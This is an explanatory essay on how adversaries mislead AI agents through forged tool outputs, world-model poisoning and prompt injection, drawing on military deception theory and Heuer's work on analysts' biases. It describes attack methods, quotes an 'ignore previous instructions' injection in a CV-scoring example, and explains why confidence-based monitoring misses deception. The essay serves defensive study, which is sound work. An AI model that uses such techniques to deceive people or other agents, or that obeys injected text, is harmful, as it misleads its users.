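# How robust AI agents' beliefs are to deliberately engineered ambiguity

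## AI agents, their picture of the world, and deliberate deception

A buyer asks an AI agent to find a safe portable heater. The agent opens a review site that ranks one heater first and lists it as having passed a tip-over test. The heater's seller created the site a month ago, and nobody ran the test. The agent then opens a page from a consumer laboratory that did test the heater and found that it keeps running when it falls over. The two pages contradict each other, and nothing on either page shows which one is fake.

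Engineered ambiguity is evidence an adversary arranges so that a target can reasonably interpret it in more than one way. Military planners have long used it against opposing commanders, and much of the theory comes from studies of those cases. AI agents became targets once people let them search, buy and run programs on their own, because whoever controls what an agent reads has some control over what it does.

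### What an agent is and where its beliefs sit

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. On its own it only produces text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine or a database. To start the loop, software around the model gives it a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a call, such as a search query. The software runs the call and adds the result, the tool output, to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer. The agent receives both heater pages as tool outputs.

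An agent's "belief" here means whatever the agent treats as true when it answers or acts, with no claim about inner experience. These beliefs can come from trained knowledge, the context or stored memory. Trained knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It may include the fact that sellers fake reviews, but nothing about a site launched last month. The context is everything the model reads as it produces its next token, including instructions, earlier messages and tool outputs. Stored memory is notes the agent writes to files outside the context and reads back later. Anthropic gives the example of an agent playing *Pokémon* that kept tallies over thousands of game steps and used its own notes to continue after each context reset.

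Information can lose its origin as it moves between these places. When the context fills up, the software has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. Anthropic counts deleting old tool outputs among the safest ways to save room. A helper agent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Anthropic is writing about efficiency and does not discuss forgery, but these methods can also remove details that would help an agent detect a deception. The notes may keep "The heater passed its tip-over test" but lose the review site's address, age and odd wording. When the agent later finds the laboratory's page contradicting that claim, it no longer has the details that would have given it reason to distrust the review site.

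A channel is any route by which information reaches the agent, such as a search tool, a database, a sensor or an informant. Some channels are much easier for outsiders to write to than others. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an adversary who can change what tools return but cannot see or alter the model's weights, its internal state or its developer's instructions. They judge this attack most feasible where agents choose third-party tools from their published descriptions, or where a document store accepts contributions from users. They place web search next, because anyone can try to raise a page's ranking, and closed systems that call only fixed programs last. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) uses copies of six sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, chosen because strangers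 can fill in many of the fields that an agent will read.

Telling agents to distrust their tools would not solve this. An agent that ignored every tool output would not be fooled by the fake review site, but it also could not help someone buy a heater. Developers want models to defer to retrieved documents because deference reduces invented facts, but it also makes the models vulnerable to forged documents. Zhan and colleagues call this the grounding paradox.

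### Two senses of "world model"

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling* that research communities use the phrase "world model" to mean different things. Two of these meanings matter for deception.

In robotics and reinforcement learning (training by reward), a world model is usually a learned simulator. In the formal description given in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), the world is in a state *s*ₜ at time *t*, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and the next state follows from a probability distribution *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The agent sees only an observation *o*ₜ that depends on the state. A simulator learns to approximate these transitions, often using a compressed representation instead of raw images. A robot can then try out sequences of actions inside the simulator, carry out the first step of the best one, observe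 again and replan. Where observations are incomplete, the agent can have at most a belief state, *p*(*s*ₜ | *h*ₜ), which assigns each possible state a probability given the history *h*ₜ of the agent's observations and actions. A deceiver of the kind discussed here changes *o*ₜ without changing *s*ₜ, as when a review site reports that a dangerous heater is safe.

A language model learns regularities in events and their consequences from text, and usually has no separate simulator. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that can learn to predict the error message that follows an invalid date. Because the agent's whole environment is text, predicting the next state and predicting the next tokens are the same task. For such an agent, "world model" means the working picture of its surroundings that it uses to predict what will happen and choose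 what to do. This picture draws on its weights, context and memory.

Most of the evidence on deceived agents concerns this implicit picture, which experimenters infer from answers and actions. This is weaker evidence than examining an agent's internal activity would give. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) accept that a network contains a world model only if some simple function maps its internal activity onto a simplified description of the world. Good performance is not enough, since a lookup table could predict every next position in noughts and crosses without modelling the game. Similarly, an agent that recommends the dangerous heater may have accepted the forged test, or it may have copied the top search result without weighing the test at all. The recommendation would be the same in both cases.

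Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attacked learned simulators directly in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*. They altered camera images slightly so that the encoder, which compresses an image into code, produced the code for a different situation. The simulator then started from a false state. In three simulated control tasks, the attack made one simulator rate the attacker's chosen actions above those that suited the real situation in 63 to 90% of trials. Retraining the encoder on altered images reduced this to between 7 and 15%. Retraining the predictor, which works out what happens next, helped little or not at all. A short theorem explains why. If the encoder gives two situations the same code, and some action turns out differently in each, no predictor can be right about both. Something similar should hold for the heater. If a forgery matches a genuine page in every respect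 the agent can check, the agent cannot tell them apart by reasoning further and needs another channel of information.

An attacker can also corrupt the data a simulator learns from. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) changed at most a tenth of the 5,000 recorded transitions in a simulator's latest round of training. A simulated running dog's score fell from 637 to 478, though a simulated cheetah's fell far less, from 838 to 806. On a pushing task, a detector scored 0.509 at telling poisoned data from clean data, where 0.5 is guessing. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for damaging changes to observations across 46 tasks and caused roughly twice the loss of reward that simpler searches did.

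These results show that corrupted input to a simulator can affect the plans built on it, but they are limited evidence about engineered ambiguity. Rathbun and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model's weights, as do Hu and colleagues in their main experiments. More importantly, Rathbun and colleagues exclude attacks that make the true situation ambiguous, because they study changes that a person would hardly notice. Chu and colleagues call the security testing of such agents "nascent" and note that the attack studies they reviewed came from a few overlapping groups and have not yet been replicated.

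### How deception differs from noise, disagreement and prompt injection

Agents struggle even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five language models in a grid game where they had to collect keys and find the exit. The models saw only a small window of the grid, up to a fifth of the tiles could be misread, moves sometimes failed, and conditions changed partway through. The best model finished half the games on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest.

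The errors in that game are random, so taking repeated readings makes them less of a problem. Suppose a sensor is wrong one time in five, independently each time. The majority of five readings is then wrong only about 6% of the time. But a forger who controls the sensor can return the same falsehood five times, and an agent that treats the readings as independent will become more confident without becoming more accurate. A forger also chooses a falsehood based on how the agent is likely to act on it, and can try another if the first one fails.

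Honest sources can also disagree. Two laboratories may test the same heater and report opposite results because one tipped it onto carpet and the other onto tile, or because the maker changed the switch between batches. An agent can investigate the cause of the difference, and both reports usually contain some information, so an agent that treated every conflict as an attack would throw away good evidence. A forger can exploit this because a fake page beside a genuine one looks like an ordinary dispute between reviewers. An agent that gives both pages equal weight moves halfway towards the fake, which is enough for a forger who only wants to create doubt.

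People most often confuse deception with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is supposed to treat as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data; it predicts the next token from all the text in its context.

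A candidate who invents a degree but writes no hidden text has planted false evidence of the kind the model is supposed to weigh. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would let the false degree through, because it is data. For the same reason, defences that mark outside text as data, or train models to ignore commands inside it, do not stop the forged heater review. Part of David C's advice still applies, namely using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, whatever the model concludes. A spending cap, for example, works equally well whether a page contains commands or false claims.

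Injected instructions and false information often reach an agent through the same channel. *It's a TRAP!* hides an injection in the location field of a calendar event, and the same field could hold a false address. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents, separates traps that try to make the agent follow an instruction from traps that fabricate evidence or push it towards a wrong hypothesis. Some cases are borderline. For example, one of its traps is a false confirmation, which leads the agent to record or submit a wrong result. This can end an investigation just as an order to stop would, even if it contains no command.

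### Three senses of robustness

Calling an agent "robust" to deception can mean that it keeps a true belief, stays suitably uncertain, or acts well while uncertain. An agent can do any one of these without the others.

It is easiest to test whether an agent keeps a true belief. An experimenter picks questions with known answers, feeds the agent false evidence and counts how often it changes its answer. For example, if an agent has read a laboratory's page reporting that a heater is unsafe, it should still regard the heater as unsafe after reading a fake review that says otherwise. But a merely stubborn agent also does well on this test, and it will hold on to the false belief if it reads the fake review first.

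Suitable uncertainty means confidence that fits the evidence, including the chance that someone controls a channel. An agent that has only the two heater pages and cannot check either should not be nearly certain. An even split is not automatically right either, because an established laboratory and a month-old site do not deserve equal trust. Suitable uncertainty is awkward to score. Zhan and colleagues measure a "drift rate", the share of wrong verdicts among the cases where the agent gives a verdict, which leaves out abstentions. Suppose one agent answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, while another abstains on 90 and gets five of the remaining ten wrong. The second agent has the worse drift rate, 50% against 40%, although it gave its user five wrong answers and the first gave 40. It also gave only five correct answers, against the first agent's 60. Which agent is better depends on how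 much harm an error does compared with an abstention.

Acting well under uncertainty depends more on an agent's choices than on its beliefs. The shopping agent doesn't need to settle the dispute, because it can buy a different heater that both pages rate as safe, look for the test certificate, or ask the buyer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game shows that, even without a deceiver, the agent that finishes the most tasks may not be the most careful. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro finished the most games, 38%, but its average score in those games was −22.3, while GPT-5 mini finished 30% with an average of −2.2. However, an opponent who can keep supplying new contradictions can stall an agent that insists on certainty before it acts. An agent can also be completely fooled by the forged review and still do no harm, if its owner lets it buy only heaters whose certificates the laboratory itself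 confirms.

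## Two kinds of deception: causing confusion and causing false certainty

The heater's seller would most like the agent to believe that the heater passed its tip-over test. If the agent has already read the laboratory's report, the seller may instead post enough conflicting reviews that the agent calls the evidence mixed and drops its warning. Military scholars treat these as two different kinds of deception. The standard account is an essay by Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig of the US Naval Postgraduate School. It first appeared in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980), a collection they and their colleagues prepared for the CIA, and they published it again in 1982.

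### Belief, action and benefit

Daniel and Herbig define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". This makes it more than lying, because a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone. The definition also gives every deception three goals: to shape the target's beliefs, to change the target's actions, and to benefit from those actions. Daniel and Herbig think a deception's success should be measured by that benefit, though people often call it a success once the target believes the story.

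In 1943 the Allies staged Cockade, a fake invasion of France across the English Channel, to provoke air battles in which Germany would lose many aircraft. It failed because the Germans never believed it. German intelligence judged that Britain did not have the forces for an invasion that summer, so the German air force stayed away and troops kept leaving France for the Eastern Front. A deception can also gain nothing even when its target believes it, as when the shopping agent is fooled but may buy only certified heaters.

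The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) uses the same three goals. The Army had previously relied on doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Defense, according to *Combined Arms Center releases new Army-specific military deception doctrine* (Marcec, 2019). Under the new manual, the commander first names the advantage wanted, then planners work out what the enemy must do to provide it and what the enemy must believe to do that. The manual allows one exception to its rule that a plan must aim at an action. "Deception in support of operations security" feeds false or confusing signs to foreign intelligence services only to make real plans harder to read. The Marine Corps also includes the deceiver's advantage in its definition, according to *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024).

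### Plans that confused and plans that convinced

Ambiguity-increasing deception, which Daniel and Herbig also call "A-type", leaves the target unsure which of several possibilities is true. Intelligence analysts expect an enemy's preparations to reveal the plan as the attack gets closer, and the deceiver tries to keep the evidence unclear until it is too late. The target may put off a decision while it waits for better information, or spread its forces over every threatened place, leaving fewer at the real one. The false threats must be plausible and too serious for the target to ignore.

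Plan Bodyguard protected the Normandy landings of June 1944. One of its main aims was to stop Germany from moving troops to the Channel coast, so the Allies threatened invasions of Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more believable than others, but the threats helped keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that Germany needed more in France. Plan Barclay, which covered the invasion of Sicily in 1943, created confusion about time as well as place. The British threatened several other Mediterranean targets, then staged two postponements of these fictitious invasions. German officers later said they had been unsure where and when to expect the attack.

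Misleading deception, or "M-type", makes the target confident of one false possibility. The target then concentrates its forces against that possibility and leaves itself weak against the others. Before invading the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 in Operation Barbarossa, Germany could not hide the army gathering at the border, so it presented the build-up as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before attacking, as it had done with earlier victims. This expectation seems to have started as a rumour that nobody planted, and the Germans reinforced it once they noticed it. According to the historian Barton Whaley, it left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Warnings reached Moscow, but Stalin dismissed them as Allied provocations.

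Fortitude South, the part of Bodyguard concerned with the Channel coast, presented Normandy as the prelude to a larger landing at the Pas de Calais. The Allies simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and supported the story with agents' reports, rumours and bombing. They had learned from the earlier Operation Cockade that the enemy must think the threatened attack possible. They had 35 to 40 divisions for a Channel crossing and pretended to have twice as many. For six weeks after the landings, strong German forces stayed near Calais to meet an invasion that the Allies never intended.

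Making a target certain of something false is harder than making it unsure. A plan meant to confuse can still work when some true reports reach the target, because the truth is then only one of several possibilities. To mislead the target, the deceivers have to explain those reports away or block them. In Britain the Allies controlled the whole German spy network, and German air reconnaissance was in decline. In the Mediterranean, independent German agents kept reporting, which Daniel and Herbig say made deception there less precise. This difference may be part of the reason Barclay, in the Mediterranean, produced confusion while Fortitude South, run from Britain, produced something closer to certainty. A misleading story also needs confirmation from several sources that the target trusts, and most of it should be true. One deception expert cited by Daniel and Herbig put the true share at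 80 to 90%.

The U.S. Army manual calls the two kinds "ambiguity-increasing" and "ambiguity-decreasing". It recommends confusion against commanders who are indecisive or avoid risk, and false certainty against strong-minded ones who accept more risk. False certainty is harder to plan, according to the manual, because planners need detailed knowledge of how the enemy collects and processes intelligence. Its definition of ambiguity-decreasing deception is narrower than Daniel and Herbig's M-type, since it covers only deceptions that reinforce what the target already believes. A ruse that led a commander to abandon a correct belief for a false one would count as M-type but would not fit the Army's definition. Daniel and Herbig add that such reversals are much rarer than deceptions that build on an existing belief.

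### Why attempts to mislead often end in confusion

Daniel and Herbig treat the outcomes of deception as a continuum from complete confusion to complete confidence in a falsehood. They put Barbarossa near the false-confidence end, and Fortitude South, just before the landings, about three-quarters of the way towards that end. Hitler and most German generals were fairly sure that the main attack would come at Calais, but they still kept forces along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

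Few deceptions mislead their target as completely as Barbarossa did, because the target has to be sure enough to stake everything on one possibility. Careful commanders rarely do that. They keep some forces back for other cases and delay the choice the deceiver wants them to make. But the false story still gives them another possibility to worry about, so an attempt to mislead that only half succeeds leaves them confused. This is why Daniel and Herbig think deceptions usually drift from misleading towards confusing and seldom the other way.

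In Operation Mincemeat, a ruse within the deception for Sicily, the Allies let a corpse carrying false plans that pointed to Sardinia fall into enemy hands. Hitler initialled the intelligence report on the documents and changed his orders. But the Allies were also spreading signs that pointed to several other targets, and the overall result seems to have been a thinner defence of Sicily and German uncertainty about where and when the invasion would come. Whether to call this misleading or confusing depends partly on whether one looks at the forged plans or at their effect on the German command.

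The evidence for the typology is historical, much of it from the Second World War. It illustrates the two kinds of deception well but is weak evidence of how much either achieved. Daniel and Herbig concede that nobody can be sure whether a target would have kept its false belief, or stayed confused, without the deceiver's help. They agree with R. F. Hesketh, who described the work of the Fortitude deception group and cautioned against carelessly crediting deception with effects it may not have caused.

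### Three landing sites

A small example shows why the distinction matters for detecting deception. A commander must defend a coast where an attacker could land at site A, B or C. The attacker will land at A. The commander gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1.

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out such a belief is. In bits, it is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possibilities. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The commander's belief starts at 1.30 bits. A confusing deception that makes the three sites look equally likely raises the entropy to the maximum of 1.58 bits. A misleading deception that instead moves the belief to 0.1 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.05 for C lowers it to 0.75 bits.

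Both deceptions reduce the commander's belief in the true site, but they move uncertainty in opposite directions. An alarm triggered by high uncertainty would miss the false certainty, while one triggered by low uncertainty would miss the confusion and also go off when the commander had learned the truth. Honest evidence that moved the belief to 0.85 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.05 for C would give the same 0.75 bits, because entropy doesn't depend on which site has which probability. A developer who monitors only an AI agent's confidence faces the same problem. Experimenters have tried both kinds of deceptive evidence on language models.

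A partly successful attempt to mislead is even harder to detect. Suppose forged reports double the weight of B relative to the other two sites. The belief becomes 0.46 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.08 for C. A commander who clearly favoured A, the right site, now considers A and B equally likely, yet entropy rises only from 1.30 to 1.31 bits.

*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a CIA study from around 1980 and the origin of the Army manual's list of maxims, gives a simple model of how much confusing a defender helps an attacker. If the defender can hold only one site and finds *n* sites equally credible as targets, the attacker's chance of finding the chosen site undefended is (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is 50% with two sites, 67% with three, and 90% with ten. Each additional site adds less, from 50 percentage points for the second to about one for the tenth. A threat to another site adds nothing if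 the defender doesn't believe it.

False certainty can do better with far fewer sites. A defender who is sure of the wrong site and puts the whole force there always leaves the real one undefended, even when there are only two. Daniel and Herbig likewise say that misleading offers the larger potential gain. The model leaves out defenders who can hold several sites or keep a reserve. A defender who can hold two sites out of three cuts the attacker's chance from 67% to 33%. A mobile reserve matters even more because it can move after the landing has revealed where the attack is, and much of the effort in both Bodyguard and Fortitude South went into keeping German reserves away.

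### Writing the two kinds as formulas

Robotics researchers have written both kinds of deception as formulas that a computer can optimise. In deceptive path planning, an agent such as a delivery drone travels to one of several possible goals while an observer tries to work out which. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) give every position *s* a cost, and their program finds the route with the lowest expected total cost among those most likely to reach the true goal. *G*\* denotes the true goal, and *P*(*G* | *s*) denotes the probability that the observer gives to goal *G* after seeing the agent travel from its start to *s*.

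Their cost for "exaggeration", which corresponds to misleading deception, is

*f*(*s*) = 1 + *P*(*G*\* | *s*) − max *P*(*G* | *s*), where the maximum is over the goals other than *G*\*.

The term *P*(*G*\* | *s*) raises the cost as the observer's belief in the true goal grows. The maximum is the observer's belief in the most convincing decoy, and it is subtracted, so the cost falls as that belief grows. Adding 1 keeps the cost from falling below zero. The cost is 0 when the observer is certain of one decoy and 2 when certain of the true goal.

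The cost for "ambiguity" is

*f*(*s*) = Σ Σ |*P*(*G* | *s*) − *P*(*G*′ | *s*)|, where the sums run over all goals *G* and *G*′.

This adds up the gaps between the probabilities of every pair of goals, counting each pair twice. It is zero only when the observer finds all the goals equally likely. The true goal has no special place in the formula, so the cost is equally high whether the observer is sure of the truth or sure of a lie. Applying both formulas to the landing sites gives these figures:

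| Commander's belief in A (true), B and C | Entropy (bits) | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| Confused: ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Misled: 0.1, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| Half misled: 0.46, 0.46, 0.08 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Correctly informed: 0.85, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.2 |

The exaggeration cost distinguishes the misled commander from the correctly informed one, which neither entropy nor the ambiguity cost can do. But a defender cannot calculate it, because it contains *G*\*, which only the deceiver knows.

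Savas and colleagues multiply either cost by γ raised to the power *T*, where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, and *T* is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could reach *s*. A small γ greatly lowers the cost of positions that take many steps to reach, so the agent takes longer detours to deceive. Another setting, α, controls how much the observer expects the agent to wander. When α is small, the observer expects an efficient route to the goal and infers a lot from every turn. This kind of deception works only on an observer that draws conclusions from what it sees, so it becomes impossible when α is very large and the observer learns nothing from the route. With α that large, the agent in their test grid took the shortest path.

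In one study with 320 participants, viewers guessed the wrong goal about ten times as often when the agent took an exaggerated route as when it took the shortest path. Savas and colleagues did not test ambiguous routes on people, because earlier research had found exaggerated ones more deceptive. Exaggerated routes take longer, so the agent used them only when it had enough time. On a simulated map of Manhattan, an agent that needed an 80% chance of arriving on time drove straight to its goal when it had 30 minutes, but headed for the decoy first when it had 40.

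Both formulas score only what the observer believes. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) study an observer who can also act, by placing one obstacle in the agent's way. They replace the older costs with two others. The first is the extra travel cost the observer expects its best obstacle to cause, given its beliefs. The second is the travel cost the agent actually faces once the observer has placed that obstacle. In Daniel and Herbig's terms, this moves the score from belief to action and benefit.

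The landing-site example shows the difference. Suppose the commander sends the whole force to whichever site looks most likely. At the start, the commander expects to meet the attack with probability 0.6 but always meets it. When confused, the commander expects to meet it a third of the time and does. When misled, the commander expects to meet it with probability 0.85 but never does.

In two simulated grids, Suttle and colleagues found that the older formulas often produced either the plain shortest path or detours towards goals that the observer could not obstruct. The new formulas mostly gave shorter journeys if the observer acted during a limited period when the agent's movements strongly affected where the obstacle went. Outside that period the results were mixed, and even within it the older ambiguity formula did better towards the end in one grid. These problems are small and artificial,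 but the results support judging a deception by its benefit, because changing the observer's belief was wasted effort when it could not affect the observer's choice.

### Two neighbouring distinctions

Since Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961, decision theorists have used "ambiguity" in another sense, for cases where a person does not know the probabilities. Suppose a reliable spy tells the commander that the attacker will roll a die to choose among the three sites. The commander gives each site a probability of one third and knows that this is right. A second commander gives each site one third because there is no information at all. Both have 1.58 bits of entropy, but only the second faces ambiguity in the decision theorist's sense. A deceiver can create this kind of ambiguity without changing any probabilities, by making the commander doubt the sources behind the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "Ambiguity-increasing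 deception" refers to the number of live possibilities, and may or may not involve unknown probabilities.

J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, writing at about the same time as Daniel and Herbig, divided deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false. This division describes what the deceiver does to the evidence, while the distinction between confusing and misleading describes the effect on the target. Either method can have either effect. Hiding an army can leave the enemy sure that no attack is coming or wondering where the army went. Showing the enemy one dummy army may mislead them, while showing five may confuse them. Most real plans use both methods. Fortitude South, for example, hid the importance of Normandy and showed an invented force opposite Calais.

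### A lie told only to buy time

A lie meant only to make the target wait can work by causing false certainty, even if the deceiver does not care what the target concludes. Daniel and Herbig list delay among the effects of confusion, as does the U.S. Army manual, but a commander can also delay without being confused. Suppose that a double agent reports, the day before a landing, that it has been postponed by a month. If the commander had given a probability of 0.7 to a landing this week and 0.3 to one next month, and now gives 0.05 and 0.95, uncertainty about the date has fallen from 0.88 bits to 0.29. The lie is therefore misleading about the date, though it may not have changed the commander's beliefs about the place at all.

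Confusion could have produced the same delay. Five double agents might report five different dates, and the commander might wait for a sixth report. Identifying the kind of deception therefore requires knowing what the target believed, and about which question, not just that it waited.

After the Normandy landings, Fortitude South became a way to delay the Germans. The Allies had expected them to see through it once the size of the invasion was clear. When the Allies saw that the Germans still expected a second landing, they kept the deception going for nearly two months. The Germans lost that time mainly because they were too sure about Calais, although they had never ruled out other sites.

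The heater's seller could similarly post a notice, during a sale that ends on Sunday, saying that the laboratory has withdrawn its report and will publish a corrected one on Monday. An agent that reads the notice may become properly cautious about whether the heater is safe and hold back its warning until the correction appears. But it would also be confident that a correction is coming, which is false. Checking how sure the agent is about the heater's safety would not reveal this false belief.

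## Why people accept anomalies that have a plausible explanation

An agent that reads the seller's notice saying the heater report has been withdrawn might check the laboratory's site and find the report still there. That should count against the notice, but laboratories can be slow to update their sites, and an agent that already believes the notice can accept this explanation and keep believing it. The report on the site is a plausible anomaly, meaning an observation that does not fit the target's belief but that the target can easily explain away. An anomaly is easy to explain away when the explanation leaves the target's other beliefs unchanged.

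Deceivers rely on plausible explanations because they can seldom hide everything. A deception can survive many contradictory facts if each has an innocent explanation that the target finds easier to accept than the idea that their whole understanding of the situation is wrong.

### The German army on the Soviet border

The army that Germany gathered on the Soviet border in 1941 was an anomaly with a plausible explanation. Germany claimed the army was there to train for an invasion of Britain. This was a cover story, a false account that gives an innocent reason for things the deceiver cannot hide.

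This story explained the troops but not the warnings. German secrecy weakened as the attack approached, and, according to Daniel and Herbig, dozens of clues to the real plan reached the Soviet Union. Some of the warnings circulating at the time were exact. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, quotes the American journalist Louis Lochner, whose informant said in late May that Germany would march into Russia on the fourth Sunday in June, which was the day of the attack. Stalin had some reason to see such warnings as Allied provocations, since Britain was fighting Germany and stood to gain from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union.

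Together, the two explanations could account for almost anything. More troops could mean a bigger exercise, and more warnings could mean that the Allies were trying harder. Daniel and Herbig conclude that the leaks helped the deception. Stalin could find even Berlin's silence reassuring, because the ultimatum he expected had not come.

Postponements also made accurate warnings look like false alarms. Whaley counts Barbarossa among at least five cases in which a source gave the genuine date of an attack and the attacker then postponed it. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, was one of several agents who lost credibility this way shortly before sending a final, correct alert.

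### How people absorb evidence that does not fit

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, used laboratory psychology to explain why intelligence analysts miss signs of deception. Heuer starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people cannot handle the world's full complexity, so they build a simplified model and reason sensibly within it. They then have to fit new information into that model.

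People tend to fit new facts to what they already believe. They need more and clearer evidence to recognise something unexpected than something expected. First impressions form quickly and resist change. In one experiment cited by Heuer, people who first saw a blurred image found it harder to identify even after it became sharper. Analysts usually start on a problem when the evidence is least clear, so they may judge it less accurately than a newcomer who sees only the later evidence. In an extreme case from the Second World War, the British tried to expose one of the German spies they had turned, hoping to make the others look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing in his loyalty however blatantly he behaved.

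People can more easily fit contrary evidence into an existing belief when it arrives in small pieces. No single report is enough to overturn the belief, and people rarely go back to read the reports together. American intelligence agencies found this pattern when they reviewed their work from before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Analysts had hurriedly compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never examined the evidence as a whole. Heuer therefore advises a deceiver who must change a target's mind to begin with strong, obvious evidence and follow it quickly with more. The same reasoning suggests that an honest source will have trouble persuading anyone if its warnings come out one at a time.

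People also simplify when a source is fairly reliable but not perfect. They either reject a report and ignore it, or accept it and forget their doubts, treating an 80% chance that it is accurate as certainty. The error grows when a conclusion needs several such reports. Suppose a conclusion holds only if three independent reports are all accurate, and each has an 80% chance of being so. The chance that all three are accurate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, but an analyst who has accepted each one will feel sure of the conclusion.

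People are more confident in a small body of evidence that all agrees than in a larger body that contains some contradictions. But a few reports may agree only because there are so few of them, just as two or three tosses of a fair coin can all come up heads. Deceivers therefore try to control as many of the target's channels as they can. Blocking a contradictory report may help them more than adding another false one, and the target may not notice the gap. In another experiment that Heuer describes, experts studied a diagram of the ways a system could fail. Those who received an incomplete diagram did not notice what was missing, though it should have been easy to recognise.

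Impressions can outlast the evidence that created them. Experimenters asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then told them at random that they had done well or badly. After the experimenters admitted this, both the participants and observers who had only watched still held the impressions of the participants' ability that the false feedback had given them. Heuer tentatively suggests that people invent causes for what they learn, and that these causes still seem plausible after the original evidence has been discredited. An intelligence officer who hears that a trusted spy works for the enemy can easily keep the impression that the spy's reports created, by deciding that the reports were true anyway or that the accusation is false.

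Heuer concedes that these experiments may not transfer to intelligence work. It is also hard to prove that any one of these tendencies caused a particular historical mistake. Heuer discussed the findings with experienced analysts on training courses, and they broadly agreed that they recognised them. He also informally repeated several of the experiments in class. The analysts' agreement is weak support, because people who have just learned about a bias may fit their memories to it. Heuer's argument is strengthened by the fact that a spymaster rarely sees evidence discredited as completely as it can be in an experiment, and so has more room for excuses.

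### Making an anomaly familiar

A deceiver can also give the target a plausible explanation for an anomaly before the anomaly matters. On 12 February 1942, the German warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* left Brest, on the French Atlantic coast, and escaped through the English Channel. Heavy jamming of British coastal radar should have been a warning. *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, from an older US Army deception manual, explains that the Germans had jammed the radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the atmosphere. R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer quoted by Daniel and Herbig, emphasised that the Germans had also strengthened the jamming gradually. By the time of the escape, the radar was almost useless and the British had not realised it.

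Gradual escalation works on anyone who compares each day only with the day before. If jamming grew by 5% a day, no single increase would look alarming, but after 30 days it would be more than four times as strong. Comparing the latest reading with one from a month earlier would reveal the change.

The British used a similar method, repeatedly sending Mosquito aircraft to bomb Berlin along the same route. On the night of 17 August 1943, eight Mosquitoes flew that route again and drew 203 German fighters to Berlin, while 597 bombers set out for the rocket research site at Peenemünde. The British lost 40 of those bombers. According to one postwar German estimate, they might have lost another 160 without the ruse.

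Repeated false alarms can have the same effect. Whaley compared 163 military operations and found false alarms before 20 of them. The attacker achieved surprise in 17 of those 20 (85%) and in 85 of the other 143 (59%). The difference is consistent with false alarms making defenders discount later warnings, though 20 cases is a small sample and Whaley had deliberately looked for cases of surprise.

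True details can also make a false explanation easier to accept. A target that checks the true parts of a cover story and finds they hold up is more willing to overlook a detail that doesn't fit. This is why the advice is to make a cover story 80 to 90% true. Before the Allies invaded North Africa in 1942, they explained the build-up at Gibraltar as reinforcement for Malta, and that story worked well. Their threats to Norway and northern France, which had less to do with the visible preparations, convinced nobody.

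Nobody seems to have tested that percentage, and it also matters which part is false. A review site could give the heater's correct price, weight and power and invent only the tip-over test. Checking would confirm most of the page, but the false statement would be the one that mattered for safety.

### Whaley's 68 cases

Whaley collected 68 cases, from sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968, in which a war, campaign or major battle opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. Heuer reports from this work that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, that 79% of the cases involved exploiting the target's preconceptions, and that there were some more or less specific warnings in every case. The older US Army manual gives a similar figure for preconceptions from a larger set that includes smaller operations, in which deceivers built on what the enemy already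 believed in 110 of 131 cases (84%).

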